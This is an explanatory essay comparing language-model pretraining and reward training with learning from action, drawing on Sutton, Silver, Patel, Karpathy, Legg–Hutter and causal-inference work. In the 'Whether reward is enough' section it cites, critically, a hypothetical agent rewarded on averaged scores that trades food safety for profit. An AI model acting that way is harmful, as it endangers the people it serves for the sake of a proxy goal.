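# Is learning from consequences necessary for general intelligence? Reward training of language models compared with embodied learning

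## Acting, observing outcomes and being rewarded

Learning from consequences means acting, seeing the result, and acting differently next time. People and animals also learn from records, which here means watching someone else or reading what they wrote. Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about whether a machine could become generally intelligent (competent at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones) from records alone, or whether it has to act in some environment and learn from the results.

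Developers train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, first on existing text and then on the models' own behaviour. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Later, it produces its own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from a model of human raters' preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a program such as a unit test (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

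In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) call learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. In their account, System A handles huge datasets well and finds useful abstractions in them, but has no built-in way to decide what data to get next. System B can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but often needs very many attempts to learn even a simple task.

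### The loop

A guest using an unfamiliar shower feels cold water (an observation) and turns the handle (an action), and a few seconds later the water runs warmer (an outcome). The warmer water is also the next observation, after which the guest turns the handle again or leaves it alone. Researchers use the word "agent" for the one who chooses the actions, here the guest, and "environment" for whatever receives the actions and returns the next observations. The environment here is the handle, the pipes and the boiler, but it could also be a game, a computer or a conversation.

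A consequence is a change that the agent's own action causes in what it later observes or receives. If the guest turns the handle and the water warms, the warmth is a consequence. If the water then goes cold because somebody has opened a tap in the kitchen, the cold is not a consequence of the guest's action, although it feels the same as if the guest had caused it.

The guest follows some rule, called a policy, perhaps "if it is cold, turn a little to the left and wait". In an AI system, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and training pushes the agent to increase it. An engineer automating the shower might give a reward of 1 for each second at a comfortable temperature and 0 for every other second, though the guest has no such number. Reinforcement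 learning is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would do badly, since it is often worth standing in the cold for ten seconds to have ten good minutes afterwards. The usual objective is therefore the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, because both the environment and the policy can involve chance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

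The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can determine which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every step, and another that spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps, the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36. The second takes the lead only after step 640. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first agent has the higher discounted total, 18 to about 4, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ the second does, about 938 to 900.

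### Predicting text, in the same terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a passage it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability of the token that the author really wrote, which means maximising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

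Suppose a passage begins "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size", but the model predicts "and". Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "size" more likely. The model then has to predict the word after "Electric force grows with charge size", so its wrong guess doesn't change the passage. Engineers call this teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the model learns to predict each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses.

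In the terms of the loop, the observation is the passage so far, and one can call the guess an action if one likes, but nothing leads from the guess to the next observation:

$$P(\text{next text} \mid \text{passage}, \text{guess}) = P(\text{next text} \mid \text{passage})$$

A language model in pretraining is in much the same position as a weather forecaster. A forecaster improves by comparing forecasts with the weather, which is the same whatever the forecast was. Pretraining also involves feedback, and each error changes the network, but the network's guesses have no effect on the text.

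Adding a reward does not by itself let a model's predictions affect the text it is predicting. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned next-token prediction into reinforcement learning, using the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The model made eight attempts at each position, writing out some reasoning before each guess, and received a reward of 1 if the guess matched the text and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens to predict, the trained model reached 23.8% accuracy. The starting model reached 20.4% when predicting in the ordinary way and 1.4% when it reasoned first. The model learned by trial and error, but its guesses did not change the author's next word. The reasoning is a partial exception, since every token the model writes there becomes part of its later input.

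Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess affects whether the player wins the coins but not how they land, so only the payment is a consequence of the guess. If the coins are biased, a sensible player eventually notices and changes strategy, but someone who only recorded the tosses would learn just as much about the bias.

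Once the model is in use, however, it continues from its own tokens, so a wrong word stays in the passage and affects everything after it. A person may reply to what the model wrote, or a computer may run it as code.

### Four things that usually come together

An animal acts, observes the results, gets food or pain from them, and does all of this with a body. Some of these things can occur without the others, but they are easy to treat as one because they occur together in animals.

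A learner can act without observing the outcome that matters. The textbook chapter *Motor learning fundamentals* describes a 1927 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Thorndike asked blindfolded people to draw three-inch lines. Those who were told "Right" when a line was within an eighth of an inch of that length and "Wrong" when it was not improved substantially, while those who were told nothing did not improve at all. Both groups acted with their bodies and could presumably feel their arms move, but only the first was given information about the length of the lines. This suggests that acting alone does not produce learning, at least in this task.

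Observing the results of one's actions does not require a reward either. Someone who has just moved into a house and idly flips the switches learns which lamp each one controls, even without a reward for doing so. This knowledge is the beginning of a world model, which predicts what an action will do in a given situation, and it becomes useful later, when the person wants light in the hall. The example is debatable, because engineers sometimes build in a reward for novelty or curiosity, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, and people may have something similar.

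An agent can also receive reward without learning anything from it. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

A chess program that learns by playing against itself acts, observes outcomes and collects rewards without a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that this holds quite generally, because an agent needs to interact with something outside its symbols that behaves consistently, but that can be a digital environment. An agent that has a body can also learn without using it to act. Newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages, and between 6 and 12 months infants get better at distinguishing those of their native language and worse at the rest, which Dupoux and colleagues class as learning from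 observation. A camera bolted to a wall is also physically present but does not act. It is therefore useful to define embodied learning as learning through a body whose movements change what its sensors receive.

### What "necessary" might mean

The claim that intelligence needs action has several versions, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

- **The learner must itself act while it is learning.** This is the strongest version. A system that became generally intelligent from recorded text alone would refute it.
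- **The learner must be able to act once it is in use.** This concerns the finished system and not its history. A model whose parameters no longer change can satisfy it, provided that its outputs affect something.
- **Somebody's actions must have produced the data.** A chemistry paper reports what happened when chemists mixed particular substances on purpose, and a model that learns from the paper gets the benefit of an experiment it did not perform. The success of language models cannot count against this version, because their training text is full of such reports.
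- **Acting is needed only to surpass one's teachers or to keep up with a changing world.** A learner could then reach roughly the level of its sources by study, and would need experience of its own to go further. The two halves are separate. A program might practise until it beats every human player and then never learn anything again.

Among the concerns Dupoux and colleagues list about today's language models is one close to the last version, that without interaction the models cannot learn things beyond current human knowledge. They also say that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, while the data they receive keep changing.

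"Necessary" also has a strict and a loose sense. A policy is only a function from observations to actions, so in principle somebody could write down an excellent one that had never been tried in an environment. People usually mean the looser claim that there is no practical way to get one without practice. Ma and Narayanan make the same distinction about bodies. They hold that intelligence without a body is possible, but concede that intelligence will probably arise first in systems that have one, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

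### How the definition of intelligence matters

McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton starts from the same definition in an essay summarised in Andy Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton*. Something that could never affect anything would achieve no goals, so the ability McCarthy defined includes acting. The definition does not specify how a system acquires that ability. McCarthy expected that a "child machine", which would improve by reading and by learning from experience, would eventually work, but judged that the programs of 2007 could not yet learn much by either method.

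Legg and Hutter looked through definitions by psychologists and drew out a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over the set $E$ of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit on reward removes the need to pick a $\gamma$. $K(\mu)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which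 observations.

Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula works as a definition but not as a test. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses) behind the weights.

The formula scores $\pi$ only on its behaviour. This matters for the question of necessity because two agents with the same policy get the same score, even if only one of them acquired it through practice. Learning is still important, since the agent does not know beforehand which environment it is in, and an agent that works this out quickly collects more reward. But $\pi$ takes the whole history of the interaction as its input, so the agent can adapt while $\pi$ itself stays fixed. A language model with fixed parameters adapts in this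 sense when it takes account of a user's correction later in the same conversation.

Other definitions make learning part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Roger Schank's, that intelligence "means getting better over time". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang's, that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Ma and Narayanan make learning from experience one of their four conditions, along with motivation, prediction and an understanding of causality. If one accepts such a definition, a system that can no longer learn is not intelligent however well it performs, and no experiment could show otherwise. Even then, the system only has to be able to learn now, so a model that had learned everything so far from text would meet this condition if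 it could go on to learn from experience.

A good reason to include learning in the definition is that knowledge can be mistaken for ability. Legg and Hutter note that ordinary intelligence tests are static, meaning that they pose one-off problems. A person with little schooling may do badly on them despite being a very quick learner. Conversely, a model that has read most of what people have published may score well even if it learns slowly. A dynamic test gives a series of problems with feedback after each attempt and measures how fast the answers improve.

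## The argument that intelligence requires an agent's own experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver have made the best-known recent argument that an AI system must learn from its own experience. Sutton invented several of the main reinforcement learning techniques and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver, once his student, ran reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go better than any human.

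In April 2025 the two published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Sutton argued for a harsher version that September in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). Between them, the paper and the interview rely on five premises:

- A system that only imitates people cannot get far beyond what people already know.
- A model that predicts text has no goal, so no answer is right or wrong for it, and it has no real knowledge to build on.
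- Such a model learns what people would say, and not what would happen.
- AI methods that depend on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that depend on learning and computation.
- Maximising a reward in a complex environment may be enough to produce intelligence.

### What Silver and Sutton want to build

Silver and Sutton begin their proposal by objecting that a chatbot answers a user's question and then usually carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. They want an agent to have one long stream of actions and observations, as an animal does, so that it can work towards a goal months away and accept steps that bring no immediate benefit. One of their examples is a health assistant that monitors a user's sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjusts its advice to long-term trends.

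Such an agent would do more than exchange text with a user. It might run code, operate a computer through the same interface people use, point a telescope, or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its rewards would come from measured effects, such as changes in the user's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of untried advice.

Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect agents to find better ones by trial and error. They suggest that an agent should learn a world model too. With one, the health assistant could compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast by predicting how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

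The proposal is meant to combine the strengths of two earlier periods. Reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, but these were closed problems with one precisely defined reward. Language models then became competent at a wide variety of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

### The ceiling on imitation

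Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a machine competent at many human skills, but they think imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. One reason is that most of the data that could still improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. Another is that new theorems and inventions are not in any existing dataset.

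They also point out that a model that copies human thinking copies its mistakes. A machine that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from it 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

Whether data are running out is an empirical question, but Silver and Sutton gave no measurements when they wrote in 2025 that progress from supervised learning (learning from examples of the desired output) was "demonstrably slowing". Developers can also generate synthetic data with a program, which Sutton calls "a big mistake" in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed, his former student, says that someone still has to decide which synthetic data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.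 For example, developers training a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat would first have to find an expert who knew what the right data looked like.

The point about new theorems is partly true by definition, because a theorem already in the data would not be new. That doesn't mean a model cannot work one out from the data. Theorems follow from axioms and earlier results, and mathematicians find new ones without doing experiments. Physics is a harder case. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel restates Sutton's position before answering it. He imagines a language model trained on everything written up to 1900 and says it probably could not come up with relativity. That prediction is testable, but Einstein also developed the theory without doing experiments of his own.

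Patel's reply is that people also depend on imitation for most of what they know. Living people did not invent the languages they speak or most of the technology in their phones. In the interview he cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that no hunter could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with this account but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Earlier, when Patel pointed out that no other animal can go to the moon, Sutton replied that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

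Seal hunting partly supports both of them. Somebody once had to find out, perhaps by falling ill, which ways of preparing the meat were safe. The community needed that experience, but a young hunter could do without most of it.

Any ceiling would apply only to imitation on its own. Developers now also train language models with rewards, so a discovery by one of these models would not refute the premise, but it would count against Sutton's stronger claim in the interview that imitation is the wrong place to start. The mathematics program AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton offer as an early success of learning from experience, itself started with about a hundred thousand human proofs.

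### Goals and right answers

Patel asked Sutton whether a pretrained model could serve as a good "prior", meaning a starting point that already contains reasonable ways to approach problems and that trial and error could then improve. Sutton said no. His argument starts from McCarthy's definition, which ties intelligence to achieving goals.

Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a real goal, because a prediction has no influence on the tokens that arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so a model cannot have prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check what people have told it.

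Most of this follows from Sutton's definition of a goal, which must involve changing the world. But the last step, from "no goal during pretraining" to "no prior knowledge", does not follow. Someone might read cookery books for years without meaning to cook. When they have to make dinner, some ways of doing it are better than others, and much of what they read helps. Reward training can likewise supply a goal after pretraining, and how much of the earlier learning is then useful is an empirical question.

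Patel argues that a great deal of it is. Language models that were pretrained and then trained with rewards have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written entire working applications. He says nobody knows how to reach that level by reward training from scratch.

Some arithmetic shows why the starting point matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Suppose that only one answer is correct, that it is 20 tokens long, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A model that picks tokens at random succeeds with probability

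$$p = \left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-94}$$

and will in practice never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that gets the answer right once in a hundred attempts will soon receive one, and training can make that answer more likely.

Sutton granted in the interview that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he treated mathematics as computation, which he distinguished from learning how the physical world behaves. He also said that the reward function is arbitrary. It is winning for a chess player and may involve nuts for a squirrel. By that standard, a coding model has a goal if its reward depends on whether its program works. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that McCarthy's definition does not require the goals to be the agent's own, since one can imagine an intelligent servant who pursues someone else's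 goals.

Patel also replies, less convincingly, that imitation is itself reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. Developers can set it up that way, as Dong and colleagues did, but this does not answer Sutton's objection that the guesses influence nothing. Patel concedes that matching a person's next word is not ground truth (a check against how things really are), but he says the important question is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later.

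### What people say and what will happen

Sutton also objects that language models learn to predict only what a person would say. A world model would let them predict what will happen, he said in the interview, but they are instead "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people".

This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because what people write often depends on what happened. A chemist writes that the solution turned blue because it did turn blue. To predict the word "blue" well, a model must have learned something about the chemistry, or at least about many similar reports. Patel goes further and says training gives language models an incentive to develop a deep representation of the world. He accepts that nobody specifically trains them to model the effects of their own actions. But he argues that denying them a world model for that reason defines the term by how a model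 is built, not by what it can do.

Patel also pointed out that a language model can predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the prediction turned out to be wrong, because "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". He was therefore asking for both a prediction and a change in the model when the prediction fails. Anyone can test a model's predictions by comparing them with events, but whether a prediction "in the substantive sense" also requires the model to change afterwards is a matter of definition.

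Language models don't obviously fail even the stricter definition. A model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, notice that it isn't working, and try another. Patel gave this as an example of adapting within a conversation. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), an essay written in response to the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought that Sutton never fully answered this point. Karpathy added that developers are also working on memory files, in which a model keeps notes as text instead of changing its parameters.

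Sutton's paper with Silver, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, defines learning from experience more broadly than he did in the interview. A footnote says that an agent may adapt to its experience "by any means" and gives adapting in context as one example. By that definition, a coding model that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is learning from experience, even though its weights (the network's adjustable parameters) stay the same. The paper also says that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation for the agents it describes. But in the 2026 podcast, Sutton replied "Their weights never change" when the host mentioned that chatbots remember things about her and learn in context.

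### The bitter lesson

Sutton's distrust of human data goes back to his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Its main claim, quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay, is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers are tempted to build expert knowledge into their systems, but methods that rely on search and learning overtake those systems as computers get faster.

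Language model developers often see their models as a triumph of this lesson, since the models keep improving with more computation. Sutton considers them both a positive and a negative example, because they use an enormous amount of computation but use it to absorb what people have written, and the internet is finite. Karpathy largely agrees with this criticism. People wrote the pretraining text and curate the examples that come after it, and engineers choose the mixture of tasks for reward training.

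Go is the standard evidence for the lesson. AlphaGo learned first from human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. Patel, however, puts more weight on the fact that both surpassed every human, even though AlphaGo started from human games. AlphaZero also used much more computation. He compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but they were a necessary step between the water wheels of 1800 and solar panels.

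Karpathy doubts that Go is a good guide. It is a simple, closed environment, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and nobody has found an equally clean way to set up the real world as a game. He also doesn't think animals learn from scratch. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth because evolution has already prepared its brain, which would be impossible if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on a great many documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

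The zebra is good evidence that an individual can begin life with abilities it did not learn. It is weaker evidence that a mind can do without consequences altogether, because evolution also works by trial and error. Zebras that could not run left fewer descendants. Pretraining, by contrast, makes a model better at matching text, whether or not acting on that text would have good results. The analogy therefore supports giving a learner a rich starting point, but it leaves open whether text can provide a good enough one.

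Karpathy agrees with Sutton that supervised learning is practically absent in animals. An animal may watch a demonstration, but nobody else controls its muscles to show it the right movement. He concludes that language models are a different kind of intelligence, which he calls "ghosts", made by imitating human documents. With further training, these models may become more like animals, or they may stay different and still be extremely useful, as planes are useful without being like birds.

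When Patel pressed him on why one could not begin with human knowledge and add experience later, Sutton said there was "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He thought this was because researchers get attached to the human knowledge, although he admitted that he was speculating about the cause. He therefore treats this premise as a generalisation from history, not a law. Later in the interview he called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of research that need not apply to the next 70. By 2026 he was saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

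### Whether reward is enough

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and related abilities can emerge from maximising reward. Silver and Sutton summarise the reason: even a simple goal often takes many skills to achieve in a complex environment. An agent rewarded only for a small café's profit would have to learn something about cooking, bookkeeping, the weather and calming angry customers.

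This hypothesis is empirical but hard to refute, because a failed attempt can always be blamed on too simple an environment or too weak an algorithm. If it is true, learning from reward is sufficient to produce intelligence but may not be necessary.

The main published objection concerns the form of the reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that a scalar, meaning a single number, cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that agents should represent several objectives separately. Suppose the café agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for profit and another for food safety, and its reward is the average of the two. A policy that scores 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for safety then earns the same reward as one that scores 0.5 for both, although the first may give somebody food poisoning. Safety could count for more, but somebody would have to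 choose the right weights in advance. An agent that keeps the two scores separate can change the balance later without relearning everything. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it is intelligent.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* partly answers this objection. Silver and Sutton admit that pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like a way to get a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a separate neural network that chooses measurements and combines them into a reward according to what the user wants. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and if the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes the combination. People can also provide reward directly, by reporting whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache is. The network still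 gives the agent a single number, so the disagreement with Vamplew and colleagues remains, although what that number measures can change.

Another difficulty is that a reward gives the learner little information. Patel notes that a language model whose reward depends only on the final outcome learns roughly one bit per episode, and an episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Someone who starts a company may wait ten years to find out whether it succeeded.

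Sutton's answer to long delays is temporal difference learning. The agent learns a value function $V$, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation, and treats a change in that prediction as a kind of early reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Say that a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a bishop, and now estimates it at 0.62. The game is not over, so $r_t$ is 0, and with $\gamma = 1$ the difference $\delta_t$ is 0.12. Training makes the capture more likely before the game ends. Karpathy is not convinced that this account applies to something like building a company, and suspects that people do something other than reinforcement learning there. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy later said that animals use reinforcement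 learning only for tasks that do not involve intelligence.

However, Sutton does not think an agent has to learn everything from reward. The agent he described to Patel has a policy, a value function, a component that identifies its current situation, and a world model. The world model learns from everything the agent senses after it acts, and reward is only a small part of that. In this design most knowledge comes from observation, as it does in pretraining, but the agent observes the results of its own actions, while a language model in pretraining learns from text about the results of other people's.

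### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton each have a company now. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding. In September it hired six people it calls cofounders, four of whom worked with Silver at DeepMind. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company plans to run its training on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

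The company wants to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia, gives the most specific description of the plan, which is to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes beyond the 2025 paper, which did not rule out starting from human data. If the plan worked, it would show that a machine can become intelligent without first learning from human text, but it would leave open whether text-trained models can too.

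Sequoia also writes that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". In Patel's summary of his position, Sutton complains that people design the environments in which language models practise, and the same complaint might apply to this agent's world. In the 2026 podcast, Sutton said that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, and Javed said that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves.

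Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They first want to solve continual learning in deep neural networks, which Sutton hopes to do within a couple of years. They then want agents to form their own abstractions and plan with them. In the long term, they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years.

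Oak Lab's founders are less hostile to language models than Sutton was in the interview with Patel. Sutton now calls the models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and puts fluent language at about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning once people use it. He doubts that Oak Lab could simply convert an existing model, because the new algorithms have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. Oak Lab would therefore train a new model from scratch.

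## What acting reveals that watching does not

Sutton complains that language models learn what people would say, not what would happen. His complaint resembles an older point in statistics, that people can see from records which things tend to occur together, but often not whether changing one would change the other.

### Seeing and doing

Imagine a gardener with 200 tomato plants, half in the sun and half in the shade, who gives fertiliser to 80 of the sunny plants but only 20 of the shady ones. The fertiliser happens to be useless. With or without it, 90% of the plants in the sun bear fruit, and so do 30% of those in the shade. The numbers of plants that fruit are:

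| | In the sun | In the shade | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilised | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Not fertilised | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42 of 100 |

A neighbour who knows only the last column will probably buy fertiliser. But the same 120 of the 200 plants (60%) would have fruited whether the gardener had fertilised all of them or none. The sun is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. It affects which plants the gardener chooses to fertilise and which plants fruit.

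Statisticians write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ in cases where $x$ happened to occur, and $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ for its probability when somebody sets $x$ from outside. Setting a variable oneself is called an intervention. If $z$ is the plant's position, the two are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x) \qquad P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

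Only the last factor differs. Eighty percent of the plants the gardener fertilised stand in the sun, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Half of all the plants do, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The neighbour can use the second formula without an experiment if they know where each plant stood, but they must assume that position is the only confounder, which the table cannot confirm. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) make the general point in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that when A and B occur together, observation alone cannot show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something unrecorded causes both. Further assumptions about how the variables are related sometimes make it possible to tell.

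An experiment avoids this problem. If the gardener tosses a coin to decide each plant's treatment, the treatment does not depend on the sun or on any confounder that nobody has thought of. The neighbour does not have to toss the coin, and could learn just as much by reading an honest report of the gardener's trial.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Confounding takes a stranger form when a learner imitates an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many rounds, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

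Let $a$ be the box that the expert opens. Each box holds the prize half the time, and the expert always opened the box with the prize, so the model learns that $P(a) = 1/2$ and $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$. Both are correct predictions about the expert.

Now the model has to play. It picks a box at random, as $P(a) = 1/2$ suggests, and then treats its own choice just as it would treat the expert's:

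$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

The model therefore predicts with probability 1 that the prize is in the box it picked, whichever box that was. The correct probability is 1/2, because the model had no information about where the prize was when it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The repair is to treat the model's choice as an intervention. The expert's choice depended on $\theta$, but the model's did not, so it is no evidence about $\theta$ and the probabilities stay where they were:

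$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the model then opens the box and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

The mistake does more damage when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose that an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats this choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

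$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The probability that machine 3 is best was 1/5 before the loss, so losing has made it look better. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Without this correction, one imitator played the same wrong machine 19 times and won 5 times, and another settled on a different wrong machine. With it, all three were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

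Language models can make the same mistake. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason to, so a name in the training text was good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model treats its own guess the same way and continues as though Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues point out that a user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but a standard network takes in both as the same kind of symbol.

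The delusion disappears if there is no hidden confounder. If the boxes are made of glass, for example, the model's input includes what the expert saw, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The delusion also nearly disappears if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the expert wins in those too.

A similar failure, known as causal confusion, occurs in driving. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an imitator that can see both the road and the dashboard. When the human driver brakes for a hazard, the brake light on the dashboard comes on. The imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on. The hazard is the confounder, since it causes both the light and the continued braking.

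Ortega and colleagues suggest training the model by letting it choose an action and then having the expert show what they would have done. This requires the expert to be present, and they regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes the delusion. For example, a trader with private information always makes a profit. A model that imitates the trader without that information also expects to profit, but loses half the time. Once its own trades are in the training data, it can learn that they are no better than chance. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one way RLHF improves language models.

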